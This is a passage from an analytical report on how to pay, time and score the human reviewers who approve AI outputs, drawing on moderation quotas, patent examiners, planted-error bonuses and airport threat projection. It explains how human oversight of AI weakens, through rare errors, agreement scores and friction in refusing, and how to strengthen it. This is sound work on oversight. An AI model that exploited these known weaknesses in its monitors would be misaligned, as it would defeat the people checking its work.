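The organisation can instead pay for the quality of the decision by auditing a random sample of approvals within a month, as described earlier. If the judges re-examined 30% of approvals and recognised 70% of the bad ones among them, a bad approval would cost the same reviewer about $206. The judges do not see the outcome, so the audit also protects her from bad luck, which an outcome-based penalty would not. But judges will miss some faults, and the reviewer will have no financial reason to look for the kinds they never find.

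### Where lending is a poor guide

A loan default is unusually easy to trace to a particular decision. It involves one borrower, has a date and a cost in money, and usually comes early. More than 90% of defaults on the Indian loans occurred within five months. Harm from AI can be harder to trace. A system that ranks job applicants unfairly may harm thousands of people slightly, without any of them learning why they were rejected. Two code changes approved by different reviewers may be harmless separately but create a security hole together. Before tying pay to outcomes, the organisation would have to decide whether both reviewers lose their bonus, even though neither may have been able to see the problem.

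Banks also make enough loans to compare one officer with another. If a committee decides on four model releases a year and one in twenty is dangerous, it will see a dangerous one about every five years. Most members would collect an outcome-based bonus for years before facing a dangerous release, even if they read the evidence carelessly. A bank can also cover a default with the interest other borrowers pay, but withholding a bonus after a disastrous release wouldn't compensate anyone for the harm. A flat salary is safer for such a committee, provided its members don't also hold shares that gain value with every launch.

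## Setting speed and quality targets: evidence from content moderation and patent offices

A reviewer on a flat salary can still lose her job for working too slowly or for disagreeing with an auditor too often. Targets for speed and agreement can push her towards one answer much as pay by volume does, and social media companies have used them on a very large scale. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that users and AI systems were flagging more than three million items a day to Facebook as possible rule violations. About 15,000 people, most of them employed by outside contractors, reviewed these items.

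### How Facebook's contractors scored a moderator

Christopher Gray, who moderated for the contractor CPL in Dublin from 2017, told Barrett that he had an average of 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items in a shift. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes a moderator in Phoenix, called Miguel, who judged up to 400 items a day in less than 30 seconds each. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

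Silver (2018), Facebook's vice president of operations, denied in *Hard Questions* that reviewers had to judge a set number of posts, and wrote that the company estimated review times to plan staffing. Both accounts may be accurate, because an estimate made for staffing becomes a target as soon as a contractor's manager compares it with one person's daily count.

The other score measured accuracy. Each week a second employee of the contractor checked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions, and Facebook's own staff reviewed some of those checks. Newton reports a target of 95% agreement, while Barrett reports 98%. The Phoenix site usually scored between the high 80s and the low 90s. Gray and another Dublin moderator said that CPL dismissed them after their scores fell to the mid-90s.

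With so few decisions checked, a moderator's score depends heavily on luck. If auditors check 55 decisions, three errors put a moderator below 95%. A moderator who agrees with the auditor 97% of the time in the long run would still make three or more errors in nearly one week out of four. Moderators so had good reason to contest every error, which they called "getting the point back". One in Tampa estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. The auditors may have been wrong that often, or they may have given in to pressure. An auditor in Phoenix told Newton that moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up.

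### What a speed target rewards

A speed target favours whichever answer takes less time. Suppose that approving a proposal takes a reviewer 5 minutes, all of it reading, and that refusing one takes 20 because she also has to write down her reasons. If she must average *T* minutes per case, the largest share of cases she can refuse is

(*T* − 5)/(20 − 5)

A target of 6 minutes lets her refuse one case in fifteen. If 10% of the proposals are bad, she has to approve at least a third of the bad ones, even if she recognises them all and never refuses a good one. She can avoid this only by reading less. A target of 8 minutes would let her refuse one case in five, which is enough to refuse every bad proposal and some good ones by mistake.

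Whether it is quicker to leave a post up or remove it depends on the screen. Gray's screen offered "ignore", "delete" and "disturbing", and a moderator who removed a post also had to choose a reason from a long menu. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL, said his target rose from 60–80 items a day to 350. He told Barrett that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. The higher target may not fully explain this, because Zaicev had also moved to another building and lost daily contact with Facebook's specialists on the region.

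Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, isolated the effect of extra work in a randomised experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures, including the errors. All participants could mark a figure as wrong, but half of them then had to supply the correct one. This half rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms.

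Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. As with the loan officers' contracts, measuring accuracy alone would have hidden the additional missed errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment in its discussion of automation bias. But both groups believed that the figures came from an AI, so the difference between them is better evidence of denial friction than of automation bias.

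A generous time limit helps reviewers who know what to look for, but more time would not have let these participants catch every error. They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of those that broke the accounting rules, and the total time they spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy.

### What an agreement score rewards

Miguel objected to the accuracy score because "Accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, he said, the score counted the decision as correct. A moderator who wants a high score therefore has an incentive to give the answer the auditor is most likely to give, even when she believes it is wrong.

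An agreement score also treats all errors alike. If a reviewer loses one point for each disagreement, she maximises her score by refusing a proposal only when the auditor is more than 50% likely to refuse it. In the earlier example, where a wrong approval did fifty times as much harm as a wrong denial, the organisation wanted the reviewer to refuse once that likelihood reached 2%. Where only 1% of proposals are bad, a reviewer who approves everything will agree with a perfect auditor 99% of the time, which exceeds even the stricter of Facebook's targets.

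Facebook's contractors also counted an error when a moderator rightly removed a post but chose the wrong reason. Let *p* be the chance that the auditor would remove the post, and *s* the chance that the moderator picks the same reason as the auditor. Removing the post then earns the point with probability *ps*, and leaving it up earns it with probability 1 − *p*. She should remove it only when

*p* > 1/(1 + *s*)

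If she always picks the right reason, the threshold is 50%. If she picks it only half the time, the threshold rises to 67%, so she should leave up some posts that she thinks probably break the rules. This scoring rule makes moderators most reluctant to remove posts that are hard to classify.

### Auditors who can see the AI's answer

If the auditor sees the AI's label and tends to accept it, the moderator can raise her score by accepting it too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much an AI's labels influence the people who check them. In the study, 410 online workers assigned themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, to excerpts from community conversations, with five people judging each excerpt. Majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels among workers who hadn't seen them, and 81 to 87% among those who had.

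A moderator who copied the AI would therefore look about twice as accurate when judged by the second group as by the first. The AI would also look better when judged by people who had seen its labels. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the answers of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its labels. The number of excerpts assigned to one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

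These were online workers doing a task with several defensible answers, so trained auditors applying a detailed rulebook may be harder to sway. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in short texts agreed with a model only slightly less when they couldn't see its answers. But two people are too few to outweigh the larger experiment.

AI suggestions can also correct moderators' biases. *Power Echoes* (2026) studied how people moderate disputes between merchants and customers. AI suggestions reduced several biases in favour of the merchant, including the tendency to side with a party who displayed expert knowledge, but strengthened another. They also introduced a new bias towards suggestions that cited a rule, which moderators found more credible. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes that language models highlight the relevant policy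 clauses for moderators. This would save moderators time, but it could also make wrong flags more credible to them.

The same survey suggests that AI could check moderators' written decisions for vague reasoning or misunderstandings. But if the model that flagged a post also graded the moderator's explanation for leaving it up, the moderator would have another reason to agree with the model.

### Favouring the AI and favouring removal

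When software flags a post, approving the flag removes the post, so a bias towards agreeing with the AI is a bias towards removal. When a user reports a post and the software recommends leaving it up, the same bias keeps more posts online. Time pressure can also bias reviewers against the AI. If Zaicev is right, his colleagues were rejecting valid flags because ignoring a post was quicker.

An organisation that finds it is removing too much content should therefore check where the flags came from. In early 2020, Facebook's software was the first to flag 88.8% of the hate speech that the company acted on, but only 15.6% of the bullying and harassment. Excessive trust in the software would have affected decisions about hate speech far more than those about bullying and harassment.

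Penalties on the company can also shift which error its moderators favour. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Networks could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures, but faced no fine for removing legal posts. Critics predicted that networks would delete almost anything that drew a complaint.

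That did not happen. In their first reports under the law, covering the first half of 2018, Facebook said it had removed about 21% of the items that people complained about, YouTube about 27% and Twitter about 11%. These figures rule out automatic deletion. They don't rule out a smaller bias towards removal, because they don't show how many of the removed posts were legal. Facebook's figure also covers only about 1,700 posts, since most users complained through its ordinary reporting button and the report left those complaints out.

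In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, moved in the opposite direction. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes, and said its software would concentrate on illegal content and serious violations, while lesser violations would wait for a user's report. It would also demand more confidence before removing a post, and would more often require several reviewers to agree on the removal. Requiring more reviewers slows removals but makes it no harder to leave a post up.

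Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Removing fewer posts reduces mistaken removals even if nobody's judgment improves, so harmful posts wrongly left up must also be considered. Meta estimated that bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. The company's figures therefore show the expected shift from mistaken removals towards missed violations, with a small measured increase in harmful content.

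### Patent examiners who had less time

The best evidence that time pressure causes approval comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who wants to reject it must find grounds and set them out in writing, while granting it requires almost no justification.

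The office's system of work credits added to the imbalance. An examiner earned one credit for her first letter to the applicant and another when she granted the patent or the applicant gave up. A grant brought the second credit at once, while a rejection could delay it because the applicant could argue, amend the application or start again. Since 2010 examiners have also earned partial credit for a final rejection.

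On average, an examiner spends only 19 hours on an application that may take years to decide. The patent office allows examiners less time per application as they are promoted, on the assumption that senior staff work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study how review time affects decisions. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners should not have received better applications.

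| Grade | Hours allowed, AI patents | Hours allowed, simple tools | Grant rate compared with lowest grade | The same, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
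| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is substantial. The timing also suggests that the change in hours caused the rise. Examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again after years in the same grade, apparently because they learned to prepare rejections more efficiently. Grant rates did not jump after pay rises within a grade, which left the hours unchanged.

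Promotion also brings less supervision, and examiners who feel less closely watched might do less work. Frakes and Wasserman can't fully exclude this, but grant rates rose even at the early promotions, where the rules on supervision did not change. Rejections for obviousness declined most clearly. They take the most time, because an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier publications to show that an invention is obvious.

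A higher grant rate could be correct if examiners with more time reject too many applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that an examiner granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than those the same examiner granted at GS-7, compared with a sample average of 44%. Since most of the GS-14 patents would also have been granted at GS-7, the additional ones must have fallen short by much more than 7 points. The foreign decisions are an imperfect measure, but they suggest that many of the extra approvals were wrong.

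Doubling the time every examiner gets per application would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points, according to the 2017 paper. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports an estimate of 19 points from the same researchers. The extra hours would cost money or lengthen the queue, and a long queue delays useful inventions. Frakes and Wasserman roughly estimate that giving every examiner the GS-7 time allowance would save more in lawsuits over bad patents than it would add to the payroll.

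Their policy proposal, which the Hamilton Project published in 2017, would give examiners more time, especially those in higher grades. It would also limit repeat applications, making a refusal more final and so less of a burden on the examiner.

A developer reviewing an AI agent's code is in a similar position to a patent examiner, because she can approve it with one click but has to explain a refusal. The effect may differ in size, though, because examiners must search for the evidence against an application themselves, while automated tests may give a code reviewer much of the evidence she needs.

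### Setting better targets

An organisation that needs a speed target should time some careful refusals, then set separate time allowances for approvals and refusals. In the earlier example, a reviewer would get 5 minutes for each approval and 20 for each refusal, so neither answer would put her behind. The refusal allowance must stay close to the time a refusal really takes, because a longer one could let her gain a break by refusing. She should get full credit when she sends a refusal, even if the AI or a colleague has yet to produce an acceptable version.

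The clock should also stop while a reviewer asks for help. Miguel lost time when he asked an expert on the floor a question, and moderators told Newton that managers discouraged them from raising difficult cases with Facebook. Both practices encourage moderators to guess.

The quality score should show wrong approvals and wrong denials separately. If the organisation has to combine them, it should weight them by harm, which in the earlier example means deducting fifty times as many points for a wrong approval as for a wrong denial. It should record wrong reasons separately, for training, so that a reviewer who catches a bad proposal doesn't lose points for explaining the problem badly.

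A weekly score is too noisy for this purpose. If 1% of proposals are bad, a random sample of 55 decisions a week will contain about one bad proposal every two weeks. The organisation should sample high-risk cases more heavily, as described earlier, and judge individuals on several months of results.

Auditors should record their own answers before they see the AI's or the reviewer's. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, working without the model's labels took about 50% longer. If auditors normally take as long per case as reviewers, that would add less than 2% to total review time for an audit of 55 decisions out of 1,500. After recording their answers, auditors can check the AI's for anything they missed and revise their own. Keeping both versions lets the organisation count how often auditors change their answers after seeing the AI's, and check whether the changes were improvements.

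## Paying for vigilance when the AI is rarely wrong

Careful reading takes a reviewer as much effort when the AI is right as when it is wrong, but it changes the result only when the AI is wrong. As the AI makes fewer mistakes, the same effort changes fewer results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed in 2025 that keeping a reviewer attentive can therefore cost more as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extended the result to other kinds of pay and proposed a remedy based on planted errors.

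### How the price rises

Let *p* now stand for the AI's error rate and *e* for the reviewer's effort, which runs from 0 (accepting everything unread) to 1 (full attention). Effort costs her *c*(*e*), and if the AI has made an error, she notices and corrects it with probability *q*(*e*). In a simple version, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so each further bit of attention costs more than the last. If she receives a reward *R* for every correct output, her average gain per output is

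*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate *Rp* and her costs at the rate *e*, so she does best to choose

*e* = *Rp*

Whenever the AI becomes ten times as reliable, the organisation must raise *R* tenfold to keep the reviewer's effort at 0.8, the level at which she catches four in five errors.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per output | Pay per error caught |
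|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.84 | 98 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 999,800 |

The effort costs her only 0.32 per output in every row. In the last row she would earn 799.20 by accepting every output unread, so only 0.64 of her pay depends on whether she does her job, and the rest depends on the AI's accuracy.

A reviewer's conscience also motivates her less when errors are rare. Suppose she gets no reward for catching an error but is as pleased as if she had been paid 10 units. She gives full attention (1) to an AI that errs 10% of the time and almost none (0.01) to one that errs 0.1% of the time. She would stay attentive to the second AI only if she took pride in the checking itself, whether or not she found an error.

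In this version, the worker's effort shrinks but never quite reaches zero, because a first glance is almost no burden. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also includes an example in which even the first moment of checking is a real burden. A rational worker, even one without bias or fatigue, then stops checking altogether once the AI is good enough. With the paper's illustrative settings and both of the worker's ability scores at 0.5, she stops when the AI's error rate falls below 12.5%.

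### What the theorems rule out

Yin and colleagues prove that if a risk-neutral reviewer's pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, her expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. This also holds for random spot checks, since an organisation that checks half as many outputs has to double the reward for each one it checks. Auditing a random sample of approvals is therefore a weak incentive when the AI rarely errs, because the sample contains hardly any errors the reviewer could have missed.

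The second theorem covers every payment rule, random or not, that depends only on which outputs were correct and never pays less for more correct outputs. This includes a prize for reaching 99% accuracy and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. For these rules, the theorem shows only that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, that minimum triples when the error rate *p* drops from 10% to 0.1%, whereas 1/*p* grows a hundredfold. The true cost may be higher, but the theorem allows for rules that are much cheaper than a simple reward.

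An organisation that knows the AI's error rate, *p*, can pay even less by adapting the pay rule to it. The proof doesn't cover such rules, because it assumes that a single rule must keep the reviewer working at every possible error rate. Suppose the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer receives 977 units if every output in a batch of 1,000 is correct and nothing otherwise. Her best choice is again an effort of 0.8, which gives her an 82% chance of being paid, compared with 37% if she accepts everything unread. The expected cost is about 0.80 per output instead of 800, and it stays at that level if the batches get longer as the AI improves. So the claim that any payment based on accuracy must cost more as the AI improves holds only for rules fixed in advance.

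The batch prize is hard to use, though. Someone has to confirm that all 1,000 outputs were correct, which means repeating the review without a mistake. And like any all-or-nothing bonus, the prize stops motivating a reviewer once she thinks she has let an error through.

The theorems also assume that pay never falls below zero. A fine of 800 for each error would motivate her as strongly as a reward of 800 for each correct output, and far more cheaply. At an effort of 0.8 she lets through one error in 5,000 outputs, so the fines average 0.16 per output, and a flat payment of 0.48 per output would cover both the fines and her effort. But each fine would be more than 1,600 times that payment, and most reviewers, like the loan officers, could not pay it.

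More realistic fines motivate less effort as the AI improves. The earlier audit scheme for loan decisions made a bad approval cost the reviewer about $206. If full attention costs her 50 cents per item, that is enough to motivate full effort when the AI errs 1% of the time, but only 0.21 of full effort when it errs 0.1% of the time.

Yin and colleagues also assume that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. In practice she has to estimate it from experience, and after 500 correct outputs in a row she may estimate it at zero. In that case, even a very large reward for catching errors would not motivate her to look for them.

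### Living with the paradox

A summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three choices a rational organisation might make, even when a person and an AI together would do the best work. The organisation might delay adopting the better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

The same summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the model, if an AI errs 1% of the time and the errors could be anywhere, holding reviewers' effort at 0.8 costs 79.84 per output. If all the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the outputs, the error rate there is 10%, and the organisation can pay for attention to that tenth alone. The average cost across all outputs then drops to 0.78 per output.

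### A bonus for planted errors

For cases where nobody can predict the errors, Yin and colleagues suggest creating some. The organisation puts a known error into a share *ρ* of the items and pays a bonus *b* each time the reviewer corrects one. She knows *ρ* and *b* but not which items are planted. Her average gain from the scheme is *ρbe* − *e*²/2, so she chooses

*e* = *ρb*

The reviewer's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of items contain planted errors and she earns a bonus of 16 for each one she catches, her effort is 0.8 whether the AI errs once in ten items or once in a thousand. Her expected bonus is 0.64 per item, half of which compensates her for her effort.

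Planting errors in 1% of items with a bonus of 80 would produce the same effort for the same expected bonus. This would require fewer planted errors, but it would make the reviewer's income more erratic and give her more to gain from learning to recognise them. A reviewer who dislikes risk would also value frequent small bonuses more than rare large ones with the same average.

Even cheap vigilance is not always worth paying for. If a missed error does 1,000 units of harm, measured in the same unit as pay, and the AI's error rate is *p*, an effort of 0.8 prevents 800*p* of harm per item. When the AI errs less than once in 1,250 items, that is less than the 0.64 the organisation pays in bonuses per item, before counting the cost of making the planted errors. Review then makes sense only if a missed error would do more than 1,000 units of harm.

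Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated reviewers on real data from a survey of Americans' opinions after the 2020 election and from research on proteins. The simulated reviewers corrected the AI's labels and chose their effort as the formula prescribes. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme cut the cost of reaching a given precision by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins. It also beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers made only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort. These results confirm that the arithmetic works, but without human reviewers they can't show whether a person promised 16 units for one item in twenty will read all twenty.

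### Why the scheme also needs good items

In the paper, a reviewer must supply the correct answer, so she can't earn the bonus without finding the error. If she could only approve or refuse, she could catch every planted error by refusing everything. That would earn her 0.80 per item with no effort, while honest checking would earn her 0.64 before subtracting 0.32 for effort.

The organisation can close this gap by adding items it knows are good and paying reviewers a bonus when they approve them. Suppose these items make up another 5% of the queue and the bonus is again 16.

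| What the reviewer does | Net gain, planted errors only | Net gain, with known-good items |
|---|---|---|
| Checks with an effort of 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Refuses everything | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0.80 |

She now earns the most by checking honestly, and her best level of effort is still 0.8. The figure of 1.12 assumes that she never refuses a good item, but she could wrongly refuse up to 40% of them before giving every item the same answer paid as well. The bonus for good items could also be smaller, since checking pays more than refusing everything as long as the bonus is above 9.6.

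The reviewer's expected bonuses total 1.44 per item. She can collect 0.80 of that without reading anything, so the organisation can cut her fixed pay by about 0.80 per item.

Even without known-good items, the friction of refusing offers some protection against the reviewer refusing everything. If each refusal cost her more than about 0.5, refusing everything would pay less than checking. But an organisation that has worked to make refusals easy can't count on this friction.

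Some of the known-good items should look suspicious. For a coding agent, one might be a command that deletes a folder the user asked it to delete. If every good item looks harmless and every planted error looks alarming, the reviewer can earn both bonuses by judging by appearances.

### People miss rare errors even when they are trying

In the model, reviewers miss errors because they choose to save effort. But people also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they have every reason to search well. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

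*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a task in which about half the images contained a target and one in which at most 30% did, usually 2 to 5%. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change, and professionals did not differ detectably from novices. The true shift may be smaller than this estimate, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

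In the terms used for reviewers, rarity raises the approval threshold and leaves *d′* roughly unchanged. Part of the rise is sensible, because a faint shadow on an X-ray is less likely to be a tumour when tumours are rare. Even an ideal searcher would then dismiss more shadows and miss a larger share of tumours. The rise is harmful when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it is at many AI gates.

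The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when some targets earned more and others appeared more often, frequency had a stronger influence than reward. A large bonus for catching a type of error that reviewers almost never see may therefore improve detection less than hoped.

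### Planted targets in the laboratory

If rarity itself causes misses, planted errors could help by making errors less rare, even without a bonus. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who took part for course credit and were not paid for finding targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly crooked Ls. One display in ten contained a T. In some blocks the researchers added 50 extra displays to the 250 ordinary ones, either all at once or spread throughout, and told the students after each extra display whether it had contained a T. In those blocks, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

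The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In the second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all of the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, since students looked first at objects that resembled the frequently planted target, and they overlooked fewer targets altogether. In a fourth experiment, where 80% of planted targets were of one kind, detection of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other kind went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

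An organisation that plants only destructive commands should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing leaked passwords. It needs to plant every kind of error it worries about, and to plant each kind fairly often. However, letters are much simpler than code, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a variety of weapons, for example, would make people more alert to weapons in general.

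Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader shown many planted targets could do better than this system for the same amount of work. Their volunteers searched artificial images, 4% of which contained a real target. Adding images with planted targets raised the share containing any target to 44%, so about four in ten images were planted. The volunteers knew about the planted images and their purpose.

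In a test using shapes that roughly resembled tumours, planting targets produced more hits than double reading but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in the ability to tell targets from non-targets. Only 14 people did the initial searching, and the test did not compare planted targets with a single reader working without them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar trade-off. One research team tried seven remedies, including forced delays and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

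False alarms can cancel the benefit of planting errors when real errors are rare. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 proposals and, as before, a wrong approval does 1,000 units of harm and a wrong denial does 20. Raising the catch rate from zero to 80% prevents 0.8 units of harm per proposal. But if the planted errors also make the reviewer refuse an extra 4% of the good proposals, those wrong denials add about 0.8 units of harm per proposal. Known-good items help here too, because they measure wrong denials and can be used to reward the reviewer for avoiding them.

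Becker's students improved without a bonus, which suggests that an organisation could start with planted errors alone and add money only if the catch rate stays too low. It should tell reviewers about each planted error they miss, so that even missed errors affect how common they believe errors to be. It may be better not to tell them the right answer for every real item, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every item was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets, probably because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find.

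### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine immediately displays a message that the image was planted.

Airports show screeners fake items partly to make threats less rare and partly to measure the screeners. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, managers at American airports look at the scores every month, and a screener who finds less than a target percentage of the fake items must take extra training. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who score below the minimum must also pass a test before they return to work. Airports therefore provide evidence about planted errors with a penalty for low scores,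 not with the bonus that Yin and colleagues propose.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. The size of the benefit is uncertain because airports that adopt such a system early may differ from others in many ways, and American performance data are secret.

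Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Real threats may be harder to find. *Individual differences* mentions miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures can't be compared directly, but finding 88% of fake threats doesn't show that screeners would find 88% of real ones.

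One reason is that some of the fakes look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After adjustment for how the researchers chose the images, 24% showed a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was inside a bag. The screeners had just spent an hour learning about such flaws and knew that every image contained a fake, so they probably notice fewer at work.

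Planted errors that are recognisable as fakes weaken the reviewer's incentive to check carefully and inflate her measured catch rate. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example can tell at a glance that 34% of the planted errors are fake. The chance that any other item is planted then falls from 5% to about 3.4%, and her effort falls from 0.8 to 0.54. She would catch only 54% of the AI's real errors but 69% of the planted ones, because she catches the obvious fakes without effort. The organisation would therefore overestimate how many real errors she catches.

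The airport programme also needed constant upkeep. The US Transportation Security Administration replaced images that nearly everyone found and re-examined those that people often missed, in case they were unrealistically hard. When airports installed new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, software problems forced the agency to switch projection off on some of them for long periods. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no results, and GAO found that the agency had no procedure for checking whether every airport had reported.

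### Planting errors at an AI gate

The safest source of planted errors is the AI's own history. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that reviewers have corrected, since these match the kind of mistakes the AI makes. An AI that rarely errs supplies few of them, so the organisation will probably have to make others by altering correct outputs. These alterations should take careful reading to find. A command to erase a whole disk in the middle of a spelling correction would be too obvious.

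The supply of planted errors can run out quickly. A reviewer who judges 200 items a day, 5% of them with planted errors, needs 10 planted errors a day, or 2,500 in a working year of 250 days. Reviewers can share the same collection only if they don't warn each other. If known-good test items make up another 5%, she has to judge about 11% more items than she would without any tests to get through the same amount of real work.

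An airport screener who misses a planted weapon does no harm, because the weapon exists only on the screen. When people review an AI's actions, the software can block a planted command after the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's tester study, but that may not be enough. If a coding agent proceeds as if the command ran, it will base its next steps on a result that doesn't exist. When the organisation plants an error by altering a real proposal, it must return the original to the queue for review. A reviewer who catches a planted leak of customer data may start warning customers unless the screen immediately shows that it was a test.

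Decisions about releasing a new AI model are too rare for any of this to work as a pay scheme. An organisation could still plant a false result in the test report that a committee reads, but somebody would have to reveal it before the vote.

Reviewers may resent planted errors. The airport screeners apparently did not mind, but a developer trying to finish her own work may feel that her employer is setting traps for her. The bonus motivates her only if she knows about it, so the organisation can announce the share of planted items, the bonus and how it will use the scores, and keep secret only which items are planted. It should also let her challenge a planted error that she thinks was correct, because some will be, particularly where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

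## Requiring reasons, blocking actions and giving feedback

Without changing pay, an organisation can also change what a reviewer has to do when she approves, or what she learns afterwards. Most of the trials of such measures come from medicine, where researchers tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs that a guideline advised against. Prescribing the drug is like approving a proposal, because it lets everyone move on. The comparison is loose because the doctor has chosen the drug herself and software flags it, whereas a reviewer of AI judges a machine's choice. Doctors also meet the patients they decide for, who may be asking for the drug.

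### Making approval cost something

The reviewer's calculation described earlier included the friction of refusing, *f*, but assumed that approving takes no effort. Let *k* be that effort, for instance the time it takes to write down a reason. Approving then costs her *pa* + *k* on average, and she refuses only when

*p* > (*f* + *d* − *k*)/(*a* + *d*)

The table uses the earlier worked example and assumes that writing a reason costs the reviewer 2 units.

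| What the gate requires | *a* | *f* | *k* | Reviewer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 8 | 2 | 0 | 45% |
| A reason for refusing | 8 | 4 | 0 | 64% |
| A reason for either answer | 8 | 4 | 2 | 45% |
| A reason for approving | 8 | 2 | 2 | 27% |
| A reason for approving that makes a wrong approval twice as easy to trace | 16 | 2 | 2 | 16% |
| A telephone call, costing 5, before approving | 8 | 2 | 5 | She refuses everything |

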